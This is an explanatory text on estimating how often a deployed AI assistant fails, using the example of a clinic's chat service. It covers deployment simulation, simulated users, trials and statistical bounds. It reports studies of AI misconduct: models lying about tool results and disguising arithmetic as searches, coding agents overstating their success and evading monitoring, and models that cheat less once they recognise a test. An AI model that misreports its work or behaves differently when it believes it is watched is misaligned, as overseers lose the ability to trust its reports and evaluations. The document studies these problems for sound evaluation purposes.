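If evaluators know how the selection works, they can model it. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) adapts multilevel regression with poststratification to thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in chat services. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 10 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. A third of all users are satisfied if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click, but 83% are satisfied if dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to click. Both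 explanations fit the clicks perfectly, so the estimate depends on a prior, as it does for the patient with a positive test.

They tested this with public data in which GPT-4's scores stood in for users' true opinions, and simulated who would click. The plain average of the feedback missed the true satisfaction rate by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on the strength of the bias. Pooled models without good information about response rates missed it by 22 to 33 points. With that information, the error fell to 4 to 13 points, which would still be too large for a clinic that needs to distinguish a 9% failure rate from a 15% one.

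Kawano and colleagues conclude that evaluators should randomly select conversations to grade, with known probabilities, because they cannot tell from the grades alone whether a correction for biased selection has worked. A clinic can draw such a sample from its own logs.

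## Gathering conversations that resemble the deployment

A clinic that has never run an assistant has no logs to sample from, but it can look elsewhere for conversations that resemble its patients' more closely than the benchmark's do. The closer the data, the less the forecast depends on weights and pooling. The clinic has four possible sources:

| Source | Who writes the user's side | Main differences from the clinic's service |
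|---|---|---|
| Logs of an earlier model | Users of an existing service | Another model answered, often in another product |
| Public chat logs | People who agreed to publish their chats | Older conversations, other people and purposes |
| Simulated users | A language model playing a patient | No real person takes part |
| A small trial | The clinic's own patients | Few conversations, perhaps from unusually willing patients |

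A trial resembles the real service most closely but costs the most per conversation. Researchers have recently checked the three cheaper sources against real users.

### Replaying an earlier model's conversations

OpenAI's method, which it calls *deployment simulation*, has a new model answer messages that people sent to an older one. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from the older model's traffic. Keep everything that came before each message in its conversation, and delete everything after it. The part they keep is the *prefix*.
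2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
3. Search the new replies with automated tools for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions that an AI grader will follow for each kind of failure. The share of new replies that it marks is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real traffic and compare.

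The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the method misses how users would have reacted to that reply. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments. The same grader marks the replies before and after release, so the comparison tests how well the method predicts the grader's verdicts, which may be wrong.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful effects on the user, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. All 20 were rare, with GPT-5.4's actual rates ranging from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. Rates per conversation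 would be higher because many conversations contain several replies.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before it first looked at the real outcomes, so nobody could have adjusted these forecasts to fit the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

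### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Williams and colleagues first compared their simulation with a set of "challenging prompts", real messages that OpenAI had selected because they made earlier models misbehave. They tested which method better predicted whether a failure would become more or less common with the next model. Across three changes of model, both methods applied to 13 cases in which a failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%).

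Five cases account for the whole difference between the simulation and the challenging prompts, and three of those concern extremism. No model failed any of the challenging prompts on that subject, so the prompts predicted no direction of change, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. Without extremism, the simulation is right in nine cases out of ten and the challenging prompts in seven. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation is right in 20 and the prompts in 16. The simulation still looks better, but there is less evidence for this than the percentages suggest.

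A second comparison used the simplest possible forecast, that each failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model. To score a forecast $p$ for a failure that occurred in $K$ of $N$ real replies, the researchers used

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Lower scores are better, and on average the true rate gets the lowest score. The simulation scored better than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse. The study therefore gives no evidence that the simulation improved on assuming no change. Some individual forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies, show why:

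| Failure | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but it also forecast that fabricated facts would halve, and they became more common. The average depends heavily on a few such categories. The April registration mistakenly listed GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and with that error the simulation ranked ahead on average. Correcting the number reversed the order, although neither difference was statistically significant.

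The simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This would be more useful if anyone knew in advance which rates would change. A clinic upgrading its assistant already has a forecast that is hard to improve on, which is the old model's failure rate in its own service. It can replay old messages mainly to look for failures that might become much more common.

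The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some failures are over a hundred times as common as others, so forecasts off by a factor of two or three would still correlate strongly with the real rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a plainer measure, a median error of a factor of 1.5. It adds that the largest errors can be about ten times as big, and that the method cannot measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

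### The environment and the conversations

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the rate had not changed from GPT-5.2 would have given an estimate that was off by a factor of only about three.

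To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Let $r(A \to B)$ be the failure rate when model $A$ answers prefixes from model $B$'s traffic, and $r(A)$ the real rate for model $A$. The error then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

The model stays the same within each factor. The first factor changes only the test environment, and the second changes only the conversations. Changing the conversations never caused an error larger than a factor of about 2.5 in any of the 20 categories, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the product's, and they have since fixed this.

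Reweighting can correct only for the second factor. A mismatched environment changes the failure rate within the cells, which violates the transport assumption even if the conversations match. If the clinic replays old messages, it should send them through its own app, with the same standing instructions and patient details that the live service will use.

Tools make this harder because an assistant that can cancel appointments might cancel real ones during a test, so evaluators have to simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues used a language model to do this for about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used a coding agent. A second model saw one real and one simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. When the tool simulator had no extra information, the second model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator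 had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

Few companies could reproduce all that. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simpler setup at the digital bank Nubank, in which any tool that would change something returns an invented response in the right format. The bank can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and has caught failed tool calls this way, but the test does not cover the systems behind the tools, their delays or their side effects. Nubank uses simulation to screen out faulty versions and relies on results with live customers to decide what to deploy.

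OpenAI now uses deployment simulation for releases. Before launching GPT-5.5, it had the model answer messages from recent GPT-5.4 traffic and used the replies to estimate how often the model would produce disallowed content. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, December 2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's current methods.

### Which conversations to replay

An evaluator with a long run of logs has to decide how far back to go. Including older conversations enlarges the sample and averages out seasonal swings, but recent ones are more like those the new model will receive. This is the relevance–robustness trade-off again, with time as the feature to match on. Williams and colleagues chose a long window for their GPT-5.4 forecasts, using conversations from 11 December to 31 January. They measured the real rates from 12 to 26 March, so even the newest prefixes were almost six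 weeks old when measurement began.

They later thought a recent window might have been better. In the median category, the failure rate varied more from week to week for a single model than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that weekly variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments, such as changes to the system prompt, rather than from users.

The right window depends on how much data there is and how common the failure is. Suppose a clinic has 3,000 graded messages from the past three months, including 500 from the past two weeks, and the failure rate is about 9%. The standard error is 0.5 percentage points for the full set and 1.3 points for the recent messages. The recent messages give the better estimate only if their true failure rate differs from the three-month rate by more than about 1.2 points, according to the comparison of squared errors in the previous section. If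 a failure occurs 100 times per 100,000 replies, OpenAI's 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 would contain about 200 cases, and the most recent quarter of the conversations would still contain about 50. If it occurs five times per 100,000, the full set would contain about ten cases and the most recent quarter only two or three.

The conversations also came only from people who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all conversations from OpenAI's staff, business customers on the Enterprise plan, developers who build on OpenAI's models, and the coding product Codex. A conversation in which a patient attaches a hospital letter would be excluded, and so would every conversation in the clinic's app, because the clinic would access the model as a developer.

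Even for the traffic they cover, the forecasts average over all users, so a check after release could miss a large error for a small group. A company with large logs could instead replay only the prefixes that match the clinic's patients and check the forecast for that group after release.

Outsiders without access to OpenAI's private logs can replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains anonymised chats from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to let researchers publish in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had three of the newer models each answer 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private logs. For a clinic with a true rate of 9%, an error of average size would put the forecast at 5.1%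 or 15.8% with private logs, and at 3.7% or 22% with WildChat. These clinic figures are only illustrative, because the study tested failures with rates below 0.4%.

WildChat was somewhat better for comparing models, correctly predicting which of two would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside auditors also can't see the new model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect dishonesty. Without that reasoning, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

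Public logs are useful to the clinic mainly because they are large. If 1% of 100,000 public conversations were health questions from second-language writers, the evaluator would have 1,000 of them instead of the benchmark's 100, though still not from the clinic's patients. The margin of error around a 15% failure rate would then shrink from 7 percentage points to 2.2.

Public logs also contain the original model's replies, which an evaluator can grade without replaying the conversations. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, some from a public dataset and some from the research organisation Transluce. The agents seriously overstated their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. These rates apply to the models people were using, so they are of little help in estimating a new model's failure rate.

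### Tests that models recognise

Real conversations have another advantage, which is that models rarely take them for tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation:

| Kind of data | Share that GPT-5.2 classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% |
| Traditional evaluations | 98.9% to 100% |

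The model relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified as tests came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider that possibility during a task, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit mentions of a possible alignment test. They found them in 0.018% of real conversations, but in 1.2% to 26.8% of the samples from two groups of alignment tests.

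Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

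Agents can also behave worse in evaluations than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in real use at OpenAI. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

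An evaluator therefore cannot correct for test recognition by adding a fixed amount to the failure rate, because even the direction of the effect depends on the model and on what it takes the test to be about. Developers do not always measure this effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's internal audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema adds that the company gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. If the clinic's benchmark consists of tidy, exam-like questions, the model may recognise it as a test, and that alone could make the 2.0% figure too low or too high.

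### Simulated users

A clinic without suitable logs could have a language model play its patients. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested how well this works. They used τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from a shop's customers, such as exchanging a lamp, while a language model plays the customer. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, and had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer. The agent was always GPT-4o. A task counted as a success if the agent made exactly the right changes to the shop's records and gave the customer all the required information.

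The agent succeeded in 50.0% of attempts with simulated customers. To compare this with the results for people, the researchers took the gap between the two success rates at each level of difficulty and averaged the gaps:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\big|$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate at level $i$, and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human attempts.

| Participants | Success rate | Average gap from simulated users |
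|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

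The 11-point difference in success between the two American dialect groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The difference was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), but that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries could be due to chance.

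For speakers of Standard American English, the agent's overall success rate almost matched the simulated rate because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. At each difficulty level, the two rates differed by 11.7 points on average. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, its success rate with the American participants was 39.0%.

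Part of this pattern comes from the design. The researchers set each task's level from five simulated runs, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time. The hardest level therefore probably includes easier tasks that the agent failed five times by chance. Small groups also inflate the average gap, because the formula counts chance differences in either direction as errors, so the results for India, Kenya and Nigeria are best compared with those for young Americans. Neither problem explains why the gap was so much larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, who did the same tasks in similar numbers.

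The simulated customers also behaved differently from people. They used polite expressions such as "please" or "sorry" in 39% of their turns, twice as often as the human participants, and asked questions about twice as often. When the researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind, they blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people. People more often misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it. A clinic that tested with simulated patients would see too few of the failures that begin when a worried patient leaves out an important fact.

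Asking the model to play a particular kind of person does not reliably make simulated customers more like real ones. When the researchers gave the simulated customers an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, the average gap from Indian participants shrank by 7.9 points. The equivalent change for Nigeria made almost no difference, and for Kenya it widened the gap by 8.6 points. The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. On the full set of 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

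The study covers one agent from 2024, one kind of task and one language, and its participants acted out scripts rather than returning lamps they had bought, so its figures do not apply to a clinic. They show, however, that a simulation can match the overall rate for one group and be off by ten points for another. Only results from real members of each group would show which groups the simulation misjudges. Simulated patients are therefore better suited to finding faults before a trial, as at Nubank, than to estimating a failure rate.

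### A trial with the clinic's own patients

In a trial, the clinic's patients use the actual product for their own concerns. At a failure rate of 9%, however, a trial of several hundred conversations would expose dozens of patients to bad answers. The clinic can prevent this by having a clinician grade each reply, and correct it if necessary, before the patient sees it. But patients then respond to the corrected reply, so the trial, like OpenAI's replays, tests one reply at a time. The clinic should also invite patients at random, because volunteers may write more confidently than other patients.

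The number of conversations depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For an expected failure rate $p$ and a margin of error $d$ at 95% confidence, the standard-error formula gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

With a rate of 9% and a margin of 2 percentage points, $n$ is about 790. A margin of 1 point would require four times as many conversations, about 3,150. To match the 3.5-point margin of the reweighted forecast, the clinic would need only about 260, and would no longer have to assume that its patients resemble the benchmark's users.

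The sample-size formula requires a guess at the failure rate, which the trial is supposed to measure. The reweighted forecast can supply that guess. Its interval of 5.5% to 12.5% gives a trial of about 500 to 1,050 conversations for a 2-point margin of error. The clinic can grade the first 200, update its guess and then set the final number. It should plan for more conversations if the grades are imperfect, because grading errors widen the margin.

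If each patient contributes $m$ conversations, and the outcomes for one patient have a correlation of $\rho$, the clinic has to allow for the dependence by multiplying $n$ by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With four conversations per patient and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so the clinic would need about 1,260 conversations from 315 patients. Taking one conversation from each of 790 patients would give the same precision with less grading, but the clinic would have to recruit more than twice as many people.

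The clinic can also save work by choosing which conversations to grade. Conversations about opening hours almost always succeed, so grading many of them adds little precision. If the clinic first sorts incoming conversations into the four cells, it is most efficient to make the number graded from each cell proportional to the cell's share of the service multiplied by $\sqrt{r_c(1-r_c)}$, the standard deviation of its outcomes. With the failure rates from the benchmark, 69% of the grading would go to health questions from second-language writers, who account for half of the service. The clinic would then reweight the results to match the true shares, and would need about 650 graded conversations instead of 790.

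These numbers are for the clinic's overall failure rate. A simple random sample of 790 conversations would contain about 395 health questions from second-language writers, enough to estimate a 15% failure rate to within 3.5 points. If 12% of those came from patients over 70, as in the benchmark, the clinic would have 47 conversations from that group, and the margin on the group's failure rate would be about 10 points.

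## When matching cases are missing or the difference is unrecorded

Matching can use only cases that somebody collected and features that somebody recorded. Suppose the clinic's app lets patients photograph a medicine packet and ask about it, and 10% of its conversations will include a photograph, but the benchmark contains only text. Matching on this feature would leave the evaluator with no cases, while ignoring it would mean using text conversations to estimate the failure rate of photograph conversations, which may fail far more often. Matching more closely or loosely doesn't solve this, because the benchmark has no data on photographs.

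### What the data alone allow

Let $m$ be the share of the target population that the source data lack. The overall failure rate is

$$R = (1-m)\,r_{\text{seen}} + m\,r_{\text{missing}}$$

If the other 90% of conversations fail at the forecast rate of 9.0%, they contribute 8.1 percentage points. Nobody has observed $r_{\text{missing}}$, but it must lie between 0% and 100%, so

$$(1-m)\,r_{\text{seen}} \;\le\; R \;\le\; (1-m)\,r_{\text{seen}} + m$$

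The clinic's overall rate is therefore between 8.1% and 18.1%. Statisticians call such limits Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, who published them in 1990. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) derives its version by assuming only that every outcome lies between two known values.

The range is ten points wide because the missing share is 10%. A million more text conversations would remove the sampling error in the 9.0%, which at present stretches the range to roughly 5% to 21%, but the range would still be ten points wide. Economists call a quantity *partially identified* if unlimited data of the available kind would narrow it only to a range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) holds that such problems are often a bigger difficulty than sampling error.

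A range can be enough for a decision. A clinic that would accept any rate below 25% can go ahead, while one that needs a rate below 8% should not. A clinic that must plan with a single figure could use the midpoint, 13.1%, which is off by at most five points, ignoring sampling error. Any other figure could be further off. Choosing the midpoint follows the *minimax-regret* rule, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains as picking the option whose greatest possible distance from the best choice is smallest.

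The evaluator also has to estimate $m$. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) recommends comparing the recorded features of the two groups and counting the people in the target population who have no match. In its example of a cash-transfer study, about 54% of the target population fell outside the study's age range. A high count is a clear warning, but a low count is weaker evidence of overlap because the groups may also differ in ways nobody measured.

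Some kinds of case are present but so rare that an evaluator might prefer to treat them as missing. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) sets a threshold for this, then combines an ordinary estimate above the threshold with worst-case bounds below it. In simulations with poor overlap, this gave narrower ranges than standard methods. It would not help the clinic much, because health conversations with second-language writers make up half of the service. If the evaluator treated the 100 conversations of this kind as missing, the range for the whole service would run from 1.5% to 51.5%.

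Another option is to change the target population. If the app passed every photograph to a nurse, the 9.0% forecast would cover everything the assistant still answered.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

To get a narrower range without new data, the evaluator has to assume something about the photographs.

| Assumption about conversations with photographs | Their failure rate | Clinic's overall rate |
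|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 8.1% to 18.1% |
| They fail at least as often as the rest | 9% to 100% | 9.0% to 18.1% |
| Their rate is within 10 points of the rest | 0% to 19% | 8.1% to 10.0% |
| They fail exactly as often as the rest | 9% | 9.0% |

The last row gives a single number only because the evaluator has assumed the answer. Stronger assumptions generally give more precise but less credible conclusions, a pattern that Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*.

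The third row is a *bounded-variation* assumption, which Manski and John Pepper proposed to replace the assumption that two rates are equal. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) sets out versions that limit the difference between groups, the change over time, and the difference between two groups' changes over time. An evaluator can combine them. Suppose another clinic found last year that its assistant failed on 20% of photographs, and the evaluator assumes that this rate has moved by at most five points, so it is now between 15% and 25%. Adding the third row's assumption narrows the range to between 15% and 19%, which puts the overall rate between 9.6% and 10.0%. If the evaluator had instead allowed a gap of only five points between photographs and text, the two ranges would not overlap, and at least one assumption would have to be false.

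When a feature is measured on a scale, as age is, we can assume that the failure rate changes smoothly with it. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* uses this smoothness assumption to tighten its bounds. If the model fails 12% of the time for the benchmark's oldest users, who are 75, and the rate changes by at most one percentage point per year of age, the rate at 80 is between 7% and 17%.

The weak point of all these methods is the size of the limit. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* criticises Bayesian methods for requiring a prior on how the missing cases differ, since there is often little credible basis for choosing one. The same objection applies to a limit of ten points unless the evaluator has some evidence for it. The paper also warns against ignoring credible information. A clinic that has tried a few photographs would make this mistake if it still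 allowed for a 100% failure rate. Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, recommend describing the absent group before varying the assumptions about it, and apply this to trials of treatments for opioid addiction. A clinician who knows who the missing people are can better judge how far their results might differ.

Usually the easiest remedy is to collect a few of the missing cases. If the clinic graded 50 conversations with photographs and found failures in ten, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate in such conversations would run from 10% to 34%. The overall failure rate would then lie between 9.1% and 11.5%, a range about two and a half points wide instead of ten.

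### The limit after no failures

Small samples are much less informative about rare failures. Suppose the clinic fears one failure above all, an answer that recommends a dangerous dose, and has seen none in $n$ independent conversations. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

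The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30, as a reminder that the true complication rate may be higher than a reported rate of zero. For smaller samples, the exact formula is better. Eight conversations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, the clinic would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

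*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact formula to plan small trials. Up to 31% of patients on a first dose of the cancer drug cisplatin may lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Seven patients are enough only because the original rate is so high.

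Conversations without failures also have to match the clinic's. If graders found no dangerous doses in the whole benchmark, its 10,000 conversations would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.03%, but the 100 in the clinic's most important cell would put it at 3%. The clinic cannot rely on the 0.03% limit because it comes mainly from fluent writers who were not asking about health. Even a limit of 0.1%, from 3,000 matched conversations, would allow up to 20 dangerous answers a year in a service that handles 20,000 such conversations annually.

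A prior can supply information that the sample lacks, but priors meant to be neutral give different estimates. After 100 cases without a failure, the average estimate is 0.98% with a uniform prior and 0.50% with the Jeffreys prior, another common choice. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) therefore prefer priors based on outside knowledge. They also warn that using the 95% limit as a cautious estimate can distort later calculations. For example, it can make a barely tested assistant look worse than one with a known, substantial failure rate.

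### Sampling where failures are likely

An evaluator who knows where rare failures occur can find them with fewer cases. Suppose the assistant recommends a dangerous dose in 1% of conversations about insulin and in no others, and 2% of the clinic's conversations are about insulin. The overall failure rate is then 0.02%, and a random sample of 1,000 of the clinic's conversations has more than an 80% chance of containing no such error.

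The evaluator could instead draw 500 of the 1,000 from conversations about insulin, and expect five errors. Since these conversations are 25 times as common in the sample as in the service, each error counts as 1/25 of one, which brings the estimate back to 0.02%. Random sampling would need 25,000 conversations to find five errors. This is *importance sampling*, which uses importance weights to correct for a mix that the evaluator has skewed on purpose:

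$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,y_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of graded cases, $y_i$ is 1 if case $x_i$ fails and 0 otherwise, $P$ is the distribution of cases in the target population, and $Q$ is the distribution from which the evaluator samples. The estimate is correct on average if every case that could occur under $P$ and fail has a nonzero chance of being sampled from $Q$.

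Suppose the assistant also makes dosing errors in 1% of conversations about blood thinners, which make up another 2% of the service. The true rate is then 0.04%. If the evaluator excludes these conversations, the estimate will stay at 0.02% however large the sample is. If they appear only by chance among the other 500, the sample will contain no blood-thinner error about nine times in ten, and the clinic will again get an estimate that looks precise but is about half the true rate. In the remaining samples, a single error with a weight of 1.96 raises the estimate to about 0.22%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

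In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to learn $Q$ from failures. They varied the names and numbers in templates of school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Failures were highly concentrated. In one template, about 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, came from problems in which two-sevenths of some balls were blue. The method starts with a uniform sample, makes the values that appear in failed problems more likely, and repeats this ten times. It then mixes in some of the original distribution so that no case becomes impossible and no weight becomes extreme.

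The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. Most savings were far smaller, and there was almost none on the template where that model failed most often. Kim and colleagues combined several answers to each problem by majority vote, which removes random errors but leaves systematic ones. They expect the method to do less well on single answers, which are what a clinic's patients get. The failure rates that the study measured precisely were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%, higher than the 0.001% implied by the 99.999% reliability in its title. The study left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study.

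A harder problem for the clinic is that nobody knows the probability of each message a patient might send, whereas Kim and colleagues knew $P$ exactly because they wrote the templates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) raises this objection to importance sampling over inputs in general, and adds that for the rarest events the search often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero.

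Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, avoid the problem by fixing the message and sampling the model's answers. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by how likely the unaltered model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Such estimates are needed because checking one answer per request can miss failures. In their test of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% when it gave its single most predictable answer, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts.

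The method requires access to the model's internals, which a clinic that rents its model does not have. It also measures the risk of only one message at a time. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the risk for one patient's question about a rash may be a poor guide to the risk for another's. The evaluator still needs a representative sample of messages to forecast the rate for a service.

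### Differences that nobody recorded

Bounds and weights both require the evaluator to know which features separate the two populations. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) studies what happens when some of those features are unknown. It divides the differences between the source and target populations into an observed part, which a model can capture from the text, and an unobserved part. A feature may be unobserved because it isn't in the text, such as a patient's other medicines, or because it is lost when software turns the words into numbers.

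Their starting point is the doubly robust estimator. With every relevant feature, it would give the right answer for the target. In practice it uses only the recorded ones, and the gap between the two results is the *omitted-variable bias*. Extending earlier work by Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues, they bound it by

$$|\text{bias}| \;\le\; \rho\; C_Y\, C_D\; \sigma\,\nu$$

The evaluator can calculate two of these quantities from the data:

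- $\sigma$ is the typical error when the recorded features predict whether a case fails.
- $\nu$ is the typical size of the weights (the square root of their average square), which is large when the populations differ a lot.

The other three are *sensitivity parameters*, and they depend on the omitted features:

- $C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in failures that the omitted features would explain.
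- $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which they would increase the average squared weight.
- $\rho$ is the correlation between the changes they would make to the predictions and to the weights. (The paper's definition squares this correlation, but the formula needs the correlation itself.)

Suppose nobody recorded whether people take regular medication, and in the clinic's most important cell, 20% of the benchmark's users and 70% of the patients take it. The assistant fails in 35% of conversations with people who take regular medication and 10% of conversations with people who don't. The benchmark's failure rate for the cell is then 15%, as observed, but the patients' rate is 27.5%, so the overall forecast of 9.0% is 6.25 points too low.

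In the formula, $\sigma$ is 0.139 and $\nu$ is 5.06, so the bias is at most 70 points multiplied by $\rho\,C_Y\,C_D$. For medication, $\rho$ is 1, $C_Y$ is 0.072 and $C_D$ is 1.23, which gives exactly 6.25 points. Medication explains only about 0.5% of the remaining variation in failures across the benchmark ($C_Y^2$). The bias is still large because the weights multiply medication's effect in a cell that is 50 times as common in the clinic as in the benchmark.

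### Choosing the sensitivity parameters

The evaluator cannot estimate the sensitivity parameters from the benchmark and ungraded patient messages, because both lack the omitted feature. Lin and colleagues suggest *benchmarking* the parameters by measuring how strong a known feature would have been if nobody had recorded it. The evaluator can compare a crude description of the text with a richer one. If no richer description exists, the evaluator can delete features from the current one and see how much the result changes.

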